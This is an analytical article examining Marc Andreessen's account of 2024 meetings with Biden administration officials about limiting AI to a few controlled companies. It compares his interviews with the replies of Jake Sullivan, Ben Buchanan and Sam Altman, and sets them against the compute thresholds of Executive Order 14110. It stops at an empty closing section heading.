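# Marc Andreessen's Claims About Biden Administration AI Meetings and the Officials' Replies

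## The May 2024 meetings and the AI policy of the time

Marc Andreessen, an American software engineer turned venture capitalist who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says Biden administration officials told him in the spring of 2024 that AI would be left to two or three large companies under government control, and that he should not fund AI startups. He publicly cited this alleged plan for a few companies as one of his reasons for backing Donald Trump in that year's election. Former officials, including the White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, dispute his claim about the plan, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he heard of no such plan. No recording or minutes of the meetings have surfaced, so the claim has to be judged from the participants' accounts and from what the government was doing about AI at the time.

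### What Andreessen stood to gain or lose

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and then co-founded Netscape. He and Ben Horowitz now run a venture capital firm whose past investments include Airbnb, Coinbase and Instagram, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Venture firms buy shares in young companies and make most of their money from the few that become very large. A government policy of closing AI to newcomers would have cut off the most promising source of such companies as of 2024.

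Andreessen Horowitz had already invested in AI companies. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) lists Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the chatbot company Character.AI among its investments. All three trained their own models. In May 2024, the month in which Andreessen places the meetings, xAI announced a $6 billion funding round with Andreessen Horowitz among the investors.

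Andreessen also had interests in large companies. He sits on the board of Meta, and Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* cites this against his claim to speak for startups. Alexander, in *Marc Andreessen*, a translated version of a Bloomberg profile, counts OpenAI among the companies connected to him. If the government had meant to pick two or three winners, OpenAI would have been an obvious candidate and Meta a possible one. Meta also had a particular reason to fear controls on AI, since it publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so on that question it wanted the same thing as the startups.

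"Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups, whose interests it contrasts with those of large technology companies. The campaign under that name became public only after the meetings. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode of 16 July, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed their new article, "The Little Tech Agenda", and said which candidate they would support. AI was one of several grievances. Fortune reported at the time that the two men also objected to the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and to a proposed 25% annual tax on unrealized capital gains, which Andreessen called "the final straw".

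Andreessen donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political committees, according to public records cited by The Free Press. His firm's influence has grown considerably since then. By February 2026, senior White House officials regularly called the firm before any other outsider when considering AI measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). This doesn't make his account false, but he had reasons to give it, and to give it in its most alarming form.

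### What is known of the meetings

Andreessen is the only source for the May 2024 date in the three reports cited here. In a January 2025 New York Times interview, excerpted at length in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, he said that he and Horowitz went to Washington that month, could not get a meeting with Biden, and instead saw "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core". TechCrunch also gives May 2024, citing his December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech's Detractors* (2025) also reports that the two men travelled together.

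Horowitz supplied the names on the July 2024 podcast. In a passage that Techdirt transcribes, he said he and Andreessen had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, "and so forth". He gave no dates, and the three names could come from more than one trip rather than from the May meetings alone, since both men had been to Washington earlier. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, described Andreessen as spending a lot of time there talking to policymakers about AI in mid-2023, and Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reported that Horowitz met lawmakers and White House officials around the end of January 2024.

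Of the three named officials, Sullivan has confirmed a conversation with Andreessen. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that its tone was very different from the one Andreessen described. Both men say they talked, but that alone does not link the conversation to the May trip.

Much else about the meetings is missing from the record. Andreessen speaks of "meetings" without saying how many, and of people "in the White House", which better describes where they worked than where the meetings took place. TechCrunch reported that it was not known whom he met, and that he complained of a young and "radicalized" staff. He may have meant that junior aides attended, or he may have been describing the administration at large. On the firm's side, only Andreessen and Horowitz are certain to have attended. The most important missing detail is who made the few-companies statement. In the Times interview,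 Andreessen attributes it to the officials collectively, as "their response", and names nobody.

White House visitor logs could supply some of the missing details. The Biden White House published them monthly, and its *June 2024 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2024), posted four months afterwards, announced 90,735 entries for that month. An entry for either man in May 2024 would give the date of a visit and probably the name of the official or aide who received him. Neither Fortune nor Techdirt cites one. A missing entry would prove little, however. Under the White House's *Voluntary Disclosure* policy, the logs cover only the White House and the two executive office buildings next to it, so a meeting with Raimondo at the Commerce Department would not appear. They also leave out visits whose disclosure would threaten national security and a small group of "particularly sensitive meetings".

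Notes or emails by the officials would be better evidence, if they exist. The public can request Biden's presidential records under the Freedom of Information Act from 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, though the library may open some sooner. American Oversight's *Records from Trump’s First Term Are Eligible for Public Release* explains that a departing president can restrict certain categories for up to 12 years, including confidential advice, which might well cover an aide's memo on a meeting with an investor. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that a single request could take 12 years to answer, judging by the backlog at the George W. Bush library. Raimondo's calendar and correspondence are more promising because they are federal agency records, to which the five-year delay on presidential records does not apply.

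### Compute, open weights and licensing

The AI policy that Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington to complain about was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

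A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model's developer. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can work it out before training begins, and because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have usually been among the most expensive to train. But a threshold is a crude instrument because it would miss distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation can give the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Horowitz complained on the July podcast that White House officials had apparently never heard of distillation.

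An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. People in this dispute mostly say "open source", which strictly implies more than the parameters. Many startups build on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. Publication cannot be undone, and officials worried that hostile users would get the models. Andreessen replied in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024) that hidden code gets stolen anyway, while public code has more people looking for its flaws. That argument comes from ordinary software and applies less well to a model that is dangerous because it works as designed, not because it has a flaw.

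Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Altman had argued for it in 2023, which alarmed open-source developers. A reporting rule is much weaker, since the developer only has to tell the government what it is doing.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In section 4.2, which contains the order's main demands on AI developers, Biden directed the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. The companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected them from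 intruders. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights and how they secured them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Until the commerce secretary set technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. Separately, owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Fortune's account of the July podcast describes the order as regulating who could operate supercomputers. That overstates it, because owners had to disclose the machines but did not need permission to run them.

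The reporting requirements in section 4.2 fell far short of licensing. Developers did not have to wait for a response, and the section gave no official the power to refuse a training run or a release. For open-weight models, the order called for a study and recommendations.

Andreessen seemed fairly relaxed about the order at first. On 30 January 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it was "quite benign" in its direct requirements, but complained that it invited some 15 agencies to take up AI in undefined ways. Horowitz was much harsher when he spoke to Axios at about the same time. He called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (established firms shaping rules to their own advantage) and singled out its approach to open source. He also thought the compute threshold was too difficult to enforce.

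Their worry about where the order might lead has some basis in the text. Biden told the commerce secretary to update the technical criteria regularly, so a later official could have lowered the 10^26 threshold. But there was also some evidence against their worry. The White House (2024) reported in January that Lael Brainard, Biden's chief economic adviser, had convened a meeting on keeping AI markets open to small businesses and new entrants.

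### Whom the threshold would have reached

Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, at $2 per chip-hour. The H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision then usual for training. Real training runs manage perhaps 40% of the peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or some 70 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

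Each of these assumptions could be off by a fair amount:

| Assumption | Useful operations per second per chip | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $2 | $139 million |
| Less efficient run | 3 × 10^14 | 93 million | $2 | $185 million |
| Dearer chips | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $4 | $278 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 8 × 10^14 | 35 million | $2 | $69 million |

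Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which works out to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a little below the base case. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours. Two dollars an hour is also a low price for early 2024, when these chips were scarce. The $140 million estimate covers only the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, so it is closer to a minimum than to a typical cost, unless the developer had mastered 8-bit training, which few had in 2024.

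Very few startups could spend that much. Character.AI's entire March 2023 funding round, which Andreessen Horowitz led, raised $150 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the order came out, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A startup that adapted someone else's open-weight model would have been far below the threshold.

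xAI is the exception in the firm's portfolio. By September 2024 it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, which could pass 10^26 operations in about a month of training and which sat right at the order's separate threshold for clusters (or at double it, counting 8-bit operations). Since the duty to report extended to planned training, xAI would probably have had to report in 2024. So would OpenAI and Anthropic, if companies with billions of dollars behind them still count as startups.

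The biological threshold was only a thousandth of the general one. Reaching it takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or $140,000, which a small company can afford. ESM3, a model released in June 2024 by the protein-design startup EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological limit. The order therefore did apply to a startup, which it required to file a report.

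## What Andreessen said, interview by interview

Executive Order 14110 did not close AI to startups, so Andreessen's claim depends on what officials told him they meant to do next. He says they told him that only two or three companies would develop AI, that the government would not permit startups, that it would control the remaining companies, and that it could classify areas of mathematics as it had once classified areas of physics. He does not include all four statements every time he tells the story, and Horowitz has told parts of it differently.

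In July 2023, ten months before the Washington meetings, Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen saying on a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", with rules so burdensome that an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers". He already expected regulation to favor a few large firms, but he blamed the firms for wanting this. After the meetings, he said that officials wanted it too.

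### The July 2024 podcast

The earliest known account is from the 16 July 2024 episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen backed Trump. Horowitz appears to be the speaker, since Techdirt's transcript puts his name above the passage and marks no change of speaker before it ends. He was contrasting Trump's simple view of AI with the complicated one he had found in "the inner core of the White House". Using "know" sarcastically, he said officials there "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models".

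Taken literally, this is a prediction about the industry. Horowitz also accused the White House of wanting to restrict AI, but he described its motive as fear of a future sentient model. He compared its approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that nobody could control. In the passages Techdirt quotes, neither man says that officials would forbid startups, take control of the large companies or classify mathematics.

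### Rogan and Weiss

Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan on 26 November 2024, three weeks after Trump's election victory, that officials had said they would not permit AI startups. He called the spring meetings "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in" and summed up the officials' plan as "basically just full government control". In the transcript by Inside Analysis, he continues, "They told us, they told us, don't even start startups." He said the officials told him there was "no way they can succeed" and "no way we're going to permit that to happen", and that AI would be "two or three companies and we're just going to control them".

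The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* punctuates the same speech differently, putting "they told us" in the previous sentence, about the government regulating and controlling a small number of large companies. The overall meaning is much the same, since in both versions Andreessen starts speaking as the officials a moment later. But it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any single phrase.

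Rogan did not ask who had said these things. Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024), whose writer watched the whole episode, calls Andreessen "obviously a smart guy" but this part "not at all clear". It sounded to the writer as if someone in the administration had laid out such a plan, which he considered improbable.

Andreessen told the story again in December to Bari Weiss of The Free Press, which disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it. TechCrunch reported that he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and described some of the staff as "out for blood". He made all four assertions in this interview. He said officials had told him outright not to fund AI startups, because AI would belong to two or three big companies working closely with the government. He told Weiss he was paraphrasing when he said officials would wrap those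 companies in a "government cocoon".

He gave no such warning about the physics remark. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, he said, officials replied that the government had "classified entire areas of physics" during the Cold War, so that whole branches of the subject disappeared from public view. He said they told him the government would do the same to the mathematics if it decided it needed to.

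A transcript on The Portal Wiki, a site about the mathematician Eric Weinstein's podcast, contains a similar exchange. In the speaker's account, unnamed visitors tell the White House that "you can't bound math", and the White House replies that it can, because it had to do so for theoretical physics. The visitors may well have been Andreessen and Horowitz, but the transcript isn't independent confirmation, since the speaker could have heard the story from one of them or from an interview.

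### Three interviews in January 2025

Andreessen did not mention the AI meetings in his interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution. (The institution dates the recording to 9 January 2024, but the two men discuss Trump as president-elect, so the year must be 2025.) His closest complaint was that Biden's Federal Aviation Administration, as part of a "war on tech", had tried to kill a drone company his firm had invested in.

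He also told Robinson that when he asked people in Washington about the government's overall strategy on technology, the answer was "zero". This fits poorly with what he told Ross Douthat in The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms* (2025), an interview that aired on 17 January. In that account, White House officials described a settled "national agenda on A.I." that they intended to carry out in Biden's second term. The administration could have had a plan for AI but none for technology in general, but Andreessen did not draw that distinction.

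The Douthat interview, which Mind Matters excerpts at length, has Andreessen's fullest account. It contains all four assertions, most of them in a long passage that he presents as the officials' own words. By his account, they said AI will be "a function of two or three large companies", which "we will directly regulate and control", and "there will be no start-ups". They also said the days when people could write code and release it on the internet are over, which would threaten open-source developers as well as startups. When asked how they could ban open-source AI, he says, they brought up the classification of physics.

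In Andreessen's accounts to both Weiss and Douthat, officials said the government would use classification if it needed to, and they raised the possibility only after their visitors said that controlling AI was impossible. He does not report a plan to classify anything.

The Times transcript puts the officials' words in quotation marks, but there are good reasons not to treat them as verbatim. The main one is that Andreessen was speaking from memory eight months later and attributes the whole speech to several "very senior people" at once, so he was probably condensing a conversation. The newspaper also called the transcript "lightly edited", in an introduction that the forum user mahatmakanejeeves (2025) copied to Democratic Underground. Andreessen also told Douthat that the purpose of controlling AI was to suppress hate speech and misinformation, and so to control it politically, but he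 did not attribute that claim to the officials.

Later in January, Andreessen appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. At 3:25:08 in the podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he lists social media censorship, debanking (banks closing the accounts of people they consider risky) and a war on cryptocurrency. He says these came with "declared intent to do the same thing to AI" and to put it under the same "censorship and control regime as social media and the banks". He does not repeat the few-companies claim there, although the conversation is about who will win the AI race.

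"Declared intent" may well refer to the May meetings, but Andreessen doesn't say who declared it or where. It is also a much weaker claim, because banks operate under close government supervision and the United States still has more than 4,000 of them.

### Horowitz's later account

On 13 February 2026, Horowitz gave his own version of the physics exchange in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Asked about reported plans to classify progress in AI, he said he had told a White House official that AI is mathematics at its core, so restricting models would amount to "outlawing math in some way". According to Horowitz, the official, a man he does not name, replied, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the material was still classified.

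Horowitz's account is the best support for any part of Andreessen's story, because he was also in the room. But he is Andreessen's business partner, and he was speaking 21 months after the meetings, by which time Andreessen had told the story to large audiences.

The two versions also differ. Andreessen told Weiss that he had raised the objection himself, and told Douthat that "we" had. Horowitz says that he, Horowitz, raised it. The official in Horowitz's account speaks of nuclear physics, which is much narrower than "entire areas of physics". That official also says "we can do that", which describes what the government is able to do, whereas the officials in Andreessen's account say what they will do if they need to. Two honest people could easily remember a conversation this differently, but the two versions have different policy implications.

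### What stays the same and what changes

The table shows which assertions appear in each telling:

| Telling | Only a few companies | Startups not permitted | Government controls the survivors | Mathematics could be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, July 2024 (passages quoted by Techdirt) | Yes, as a forecast | No | No | No |
| Andreessen to Rogan, November 2024 (transcribed passage) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
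| Andreessen to Weiss, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen to Robinson, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Andreessen to Douthat, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen to Fridman, January 2025 (passage on AI) | No | No | A "control regime" for AI in general | No |
| Horowitz, February 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, as something the government is able to do |

Some of the gaps mean little, because Robinson did not ask about AI policy and Horowitz's 2026 interviewer asked only about classification. When Andreessen describes the meetings in detail, he is fairly consistent. He gives the number as "two or three" to Rogan, Weiss and Douthat, and the phrase "entire areas of physics" appears in both tellings that mention classification. This is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because people who repeat a story often settle on a wording.

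The part about startups changes the most between interviews. Andreessen told Rogan that officials said not to start them, told Weiss that they said not to fund them, and told Douthat that they said there would not be any. A venture capitalist could hear the first two as advice about a bad investment. They become threats only with the added words that officials would not "permit" startups or that "that's not happening".

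### Forecast or prohibition

The most important distinction in this dispute is between "only a few companies will be able to build the largest models" and "we will allow only a few companies to build them." The first is a forecast about costs, while the second is a decision to use state power against new companies. The forecast was reasonable in 2024, when a single training run at the order's reporting threshold would have cost at least about $100 million. An official could have believed it while wishing for more competition.

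Andreessen accepted part of the forecast. He told Fridman that only the large cloud computing companies and foreign governments' investment funds could provide a model developer with billions of dollars. But he also counted at least six companies with world-class models, and said that rivals had caught up with OpenAI remarkably fast. He evidently thought that most startups couldn't afford to build the biggest models, but that the forecast of two or three companies was too low.

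Andreessen's account appears to have changed from a forecast in July to a prohibition in November. If so, a natural explanation is that officials said something like "this will come down to two or three companies, and we will regulate them closely", and that Andreessen, who had been warning about a government-protected cartel since 2023, came to remember this as a plan to create a cartel. The Rogan interview gives some support for this explanation, since Andreessen said "no way they can succeed" and "no way we're going to permit that" one after the other. An official might have said the first, and Andreessen might have added the second.

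However, the evidence for a change is weaker than it looks. Horowitz spoke in July and Andreessen in November, so no one has shown that Andreessen himself changed his account. Horowitz was also sarcastically describing White House thinking rather than recounting a meeting.

It is still odd that the stronger claim does not appear in the July passages. The two men were explaining to the public why they were backing Trump, and a White House threat to ban AI startups would have been their best argument. They may have held back because Biden was still president and running for reelection, and his officials could have made trouble for the firm's companies. Andreessen told Douthat that before the meetings "we were trying to keep our heads down". But caution can't explain much, because on the same podcast Horowitz named three of the officials they had met and accused the chairman of the Securities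 and Exchange Commission of running a campaign against crypto. On balance, the July passages make a misunderstanding more likely but don't come close to proving one.

### The meetings and the endorsement

Andreessen gave his simplest account of how the meetings affected his politics as a joke. When Rogan asked what you do when you leave a meeting like that, Andreessen smiled and answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" At least six weeks passed between the May meetings and the announcement of his endorsement on 16 July, though the Washington Examiner took the joke almost literally and wrote that he "walked out the door and endorsed Trump". In between, he and Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey. Andreessen said on the July podcast that they "confirmed" the Republican platform's promises on AI at the dinner, including the repeal of Biden's order.

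Andreessen also told Rogan in the same interview that banks had cut off about 30 technology founders in four years, and that this was "one of the reasons we ended up supporting Trump". The July podcast had covered crypto and taxes as well as AI, and *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted the two men's broader fear that "the future of our business" was "literally at stake".

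Andreessen gave his most careful explanation in the Douthat interview. The administration's treatment of crypto came first and puzzled the partners, who hoped it would pass. He said they realized they had to get involved in politics when the administration "threatened to do the same thing to A.I." In this account, the meetings were the last in a series of grievances, and they mattered because they seemed to show that crypto was not an isolated case.

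He gave Robinson a longer explanation that did not involve the meetings. Asked how a loyal Democrat had come to support Trump, he went back to 2013, when young employees at social media companies began pressing for controls on hate speech and misinformation. By 2018 or 2019 he was wondering what was going on in the industry, and he called the four years after 2020 "completely insane". The different explanations are compatible, since he could have drifted away from the party for a decade and still needed something to make him act. But he had plenty of reasons to oppose Biden without the few-companies claim, so his endorsement of Trump is poor evidence that officials said what he remembers.

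## How former officials and Sam Altman answered

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, disputed Andreessen's claim on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, on 4 March 2025. Buchanan should know whether the administration planned to leave AI to two or three companies, since it would hardly have kept such a plan from its own AI adviser. But even if there was no plan, an aide could have talked loosely to Andreessen as though there were one. Andreessen has not said who was speaking, so each official can answer only for the conversations he heard himself.

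Buchanan also had his own work to defend. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls him the architect of Biden's "diffusion" rules, which would have limited exports of advanced AI chips. If the public believed that Biden's AI policy was designed to crush startups, both Buchanan's and the president's reputations would suffer.

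### Jake Sullivan's recollection

Sullivan, the national security adviser, answered in a phone interview with Axios in January 2025, with three days left in office. He remembered Andreessen making a foreign policy argument. Sullivan saw it as his job to worry about what could go wrong with AI, and Andreessen told him he should also consider why the world would be better off running AI applications on "American rails" than on another country's. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point".

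Sullivan describes a friendlier conversation than the ones Andreessen describes, but he doesn't deny much. He recounts what Andreessen said but not his own side of the conversation, and in the remarks Axios quotes, he does not mention startups, government control or classified mathematics. Andreessen recounts the officials' words at length but says little about what he said himself, beyond his objection about open source. The accounts overlap so little that both could be accurate even if the men were describing the same meeting.

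Ross Douthat had already suggested to Andreessen that the administration would say it wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. Andreessen laughed and, in the exchange excerpted by Mind Matters, answered that this "would be great compared to what we actually got". Sullivan's recollection is much closer to Douthat's version.

Sullivan's other remarks in the Axios interview offer some support for both sides. He said that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space technology and the internet, had developed outside the government and its system of security clearances, in private companies with the power of nation-states. He expected "a new model of relationship" between those companies and the government, which might consist of regulation and some government support or "something more ambitious than that".

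An investor who heard this in May 2024 could easily have taken it for a plan to control the leading companies. Sullivan compared AI with nuclear technology to point out a difference between them, and he did not propose making AI research secret. But if Sullivan, as national security adviser, thought about AI in these terms, it is quite believable that he or a colleague brought up classified physics when a visitor said the government could not control mathematics.

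Sullivan said that some of the smartest people he knew were still working out what the new relationship should look like. That is hard to reconcile with the settled "national agenda" that Andreessen says officials described eight months earlier. Such an agenda could still have existed, because Biden's party had lost the election by then and an outgoing official had no reason to bring up abandoned plans for a second term.

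Axios also reported that every background conversation its reporters had with Biden's top officials came back to China. According to Axios, the officials also worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but calculated every move to keep China from winning. This is evidence against Andreessen's theory that the government wanted to control AI for political censorship. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that officials wanted only a few AI companies, since a government preoccupied with Chinese spying might well prefer to have only a few companies to protect from it.

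### What Sullivan said after leaving office

Sullivan, by then teaching at Harvard, talked about AI at greater length in mid-2025 in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that as national security adviser he had met the heads of all the frontier AI labs, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were skeptical of AI. The investors presumably included Andreessen.

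Several of his views in that interview are hard to reconcile with wanting to leave AI to two or three companies. He listed the concentration of wealth and power in "a very few" hands among AI's main economic risks. He thought AI's future was too uncertain for the government to dictate detailed rules. He also wanted the world to use American AI and chips, and he remembers Andreessen making the same case to him.

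But he favored having rules and standards ready, so that Congress or the president could apply them if the technology required it. This resembles the conditional version of the physics remark, in which officials said they would classify mathematics if they needed to. An official may see holding a power in reserve as ordinary prudence, but a startup investor has to consider what his companies would be worth if the government used it.

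Sullivan made one admission that supports Horowitz's complaint that the White House had little practical understanding of AI. The host said he had heard that White House staff still had no ChatGPT or similar tool at work. Sullivan acknowledged the "disconnect" and said he had used such tools much less in office, when he was working on AI policy every day, than he did afterwards. Officials with little practical experience of AI could have overestimated how easily a government could control it, and passed that view on to visitors who understood the technology better.

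Sullivan expressed these views more than six months after leaving office, in response to general questions about AI, so they are evidence of what he believed but not of what he or anyone else told Andreessen. Horowitz also named Jeff Zients and Gina Raimondo as officials he and Andreessen had met, but neither Axios nor Techdirt quotes a reply from them. TechCrunch (2024) noted soon after the Weiss interview that nobody knew how the other participants would recall the meetings.

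### Sam Altman's denial

On her podcast in December 2024, Bari Weiss asked Altman about Andreessen's claim. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He also called regulation that reduces competition in AI "a very bad thing".

Weiss then asked whether OpenAI and other AI companies had been meeting with the administration to discuss such an arrangement. Altman said he had met with officials and other companies, but that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience. He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan.

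Altman was not describing the meetings Andreessen attended, so his account doesn't show what officials said there. Officials might have spoken more freely to an investor than to the companies they hoped to control, or they might have been waiting for a second term to approach those companies. Altman's remark about competence is even weaker evidence, because an incompetent administration can still have an ambitious plan.

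Altman's answer has some value because OpenAI was the leading AI developer in 2024 and would have been on almost anyone's list of two or three companies. The government could not have run the scheme without eventually telling the companies involved. Altman had also dealt directly with Raimondo, whom he called "fantastic" and thought more alert to AI than the administration as a whole.

By a rough calculation, Altman's denial should lower an undecided person's estimate that the plan was real from 50% to about 43%. This assumes that, if the plan was real, there was a 50% chance OpenAI had heard of it by December 2024, and that Altman would have denied it half the time even if he had heard. He would then have denied it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If there was no plan, he would almost certainly have denied it.

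If an official attended all of Andreessen's meetings and would also make a false denial half the time, his denial should lower the chance that anyone described such a plan there from 50% to 33%. These percentages are guesses, but the second denial is stronger evidence because an official who was present cannot have failed to hear about the plan.

Altman had obvious reasons to deny the claim, because it made OpenAI look like the beneficiary of a government cartel and his 2023 call for licensing had given startups grounds for suspicion. Weiss raised the startups' complaint that OpenAI and other large companies wanted regulation as a barrier to smaller rivals. Altman answered that he was calling only for rules on "new and untested" work at the frontier.

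Altman had at least one reason to agree with Andreessen, though. Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country into the age of AI’* (2024) reported on 13 December that he planned to give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund, as technology executives sought better relations with the incoming president. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was already one of Trump's closest allies. Confirming a story about Biden's hostility to startups would have been an easy way to please the new administration. Altman did call Biden's officials ineffective and said they should have focused on building AI infrastructure and supply chains in the United States, but he went no further, which counts slightly in favor of his honesty.

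Altman's description of the rules he wanted also suggests how a misunderstanding could have arisen. He told Weiss that safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others". An official who supported such rules might have told Andreessen that the government would regulate two or three large companies. Andreessen could have taken this to mean that only two or three companies would be allowed to exist, although the rules were limited to large companies so that startups would be left alone. This would explain the number of companies and the talk of control, but not "there will be no start-ups", which Andreessen also attributes to the officials.

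### David Sacks and the move to Anthropic

The dispute resumed on 1 March 2026, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X to the clip of Andreessen telling the story to Weiss. Sacks called the account "true" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of the conservative Media Research Center.

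Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the technology of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had sought to limit military use of its AI. Sacks could now use Andreessen's old story to link Anthropic with an unpopular policy of the previous administration.

Sacks did not witness the meetings, which took place seven months before Trump appointed him in December 2024, and he gave no reason in his post for calling the story true. Like Andreessen, he stood to gain from rules that favored startups. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by a group critical of corporate influence in government, lists the AI coding startup Replit and the defense company Anduril among the investments of Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded.

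He was broadly right about the hiring. The LessWrong post, citing a report by the news site Semafor, names three people from Biden's AI team whom Anthropic had taken on: Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Buchanan. Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and Chhabra had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Semafor published its report before Trump signed his 2025 budget bill on 4 July, so Anthropic had taken on all three within six months of Biden leaving office. Semafor also noted that Anthropic employed Republican-aligned policy staff, including Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan.

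The hiring is weak evidence for Andreessen's story. Anthropic wanted people who understood AI policy and national security, and many people with that expertise had recently worked for Biden. MRC Free Speech America claims that the officials behind the alleged plan went to Anthropic, but it names none of them and offers no evidence that they had met Andreessen. Kelly would not fit well with his description of people in the "inner core" of the White House, since by May 2024 she was at the Commerce Department.

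Anthropic could plausibly have been one of the two or three protected companies in Andreessen's account, so anyone who works there now has a professional reason, as well as a political one, to reject the story. This applies particularly to Buchanan's later statements, and also to his March 2025 interview if he was already in talks with the company.

In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to an earlier attack by Sacks over the company's calls for more AI regulation. He published a long post disputing "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that he stressed the company's agreement with the Trump administration on "key areas of AI policy". The post came more than four months before Sacks endorsed Andreessen's story, so it was not a reply to the charge about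 Biden's staff.

### Interests and memory on both sides

Sullivan's interests resemble Buchanan's. He told Axios that he wanted to work on the relationship between government and AI companies in the private sector, where a reputation for threatening startups would not help him. He would also have been defending the administration he still served. These interests are good reasons to read his answer carefully, but they are no stronger than Andreessen's interests in telling the story.

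Neither Sullivan's nor Andreessen's memory is clearly more reliable. Sullivan was speaking about eight months after the May meetings, the same week the Times released Andreessen's interview with Douthat. As national security adviser, he had thousands of appointments, and he may have remembered only the argument from this one that struck him as new. Andreessen had far more reason to remember a threat to his business, but his earlier warnings about regulation may have primed him to hear a threat in an ambiguous answer.

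Both sides may be telling the truth as they remember it. Officials who had talked about closely overseeing a few frontier developers could honestly deny planning to ban new companies, and Andreessen could honestly believe he had heard such a plan. But the statement he reports about there being no startups leaves little room for misunderstanding. It would be much easier to check if he named the person who said it.

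## How the claims compare with government policy, 2023 to 2026

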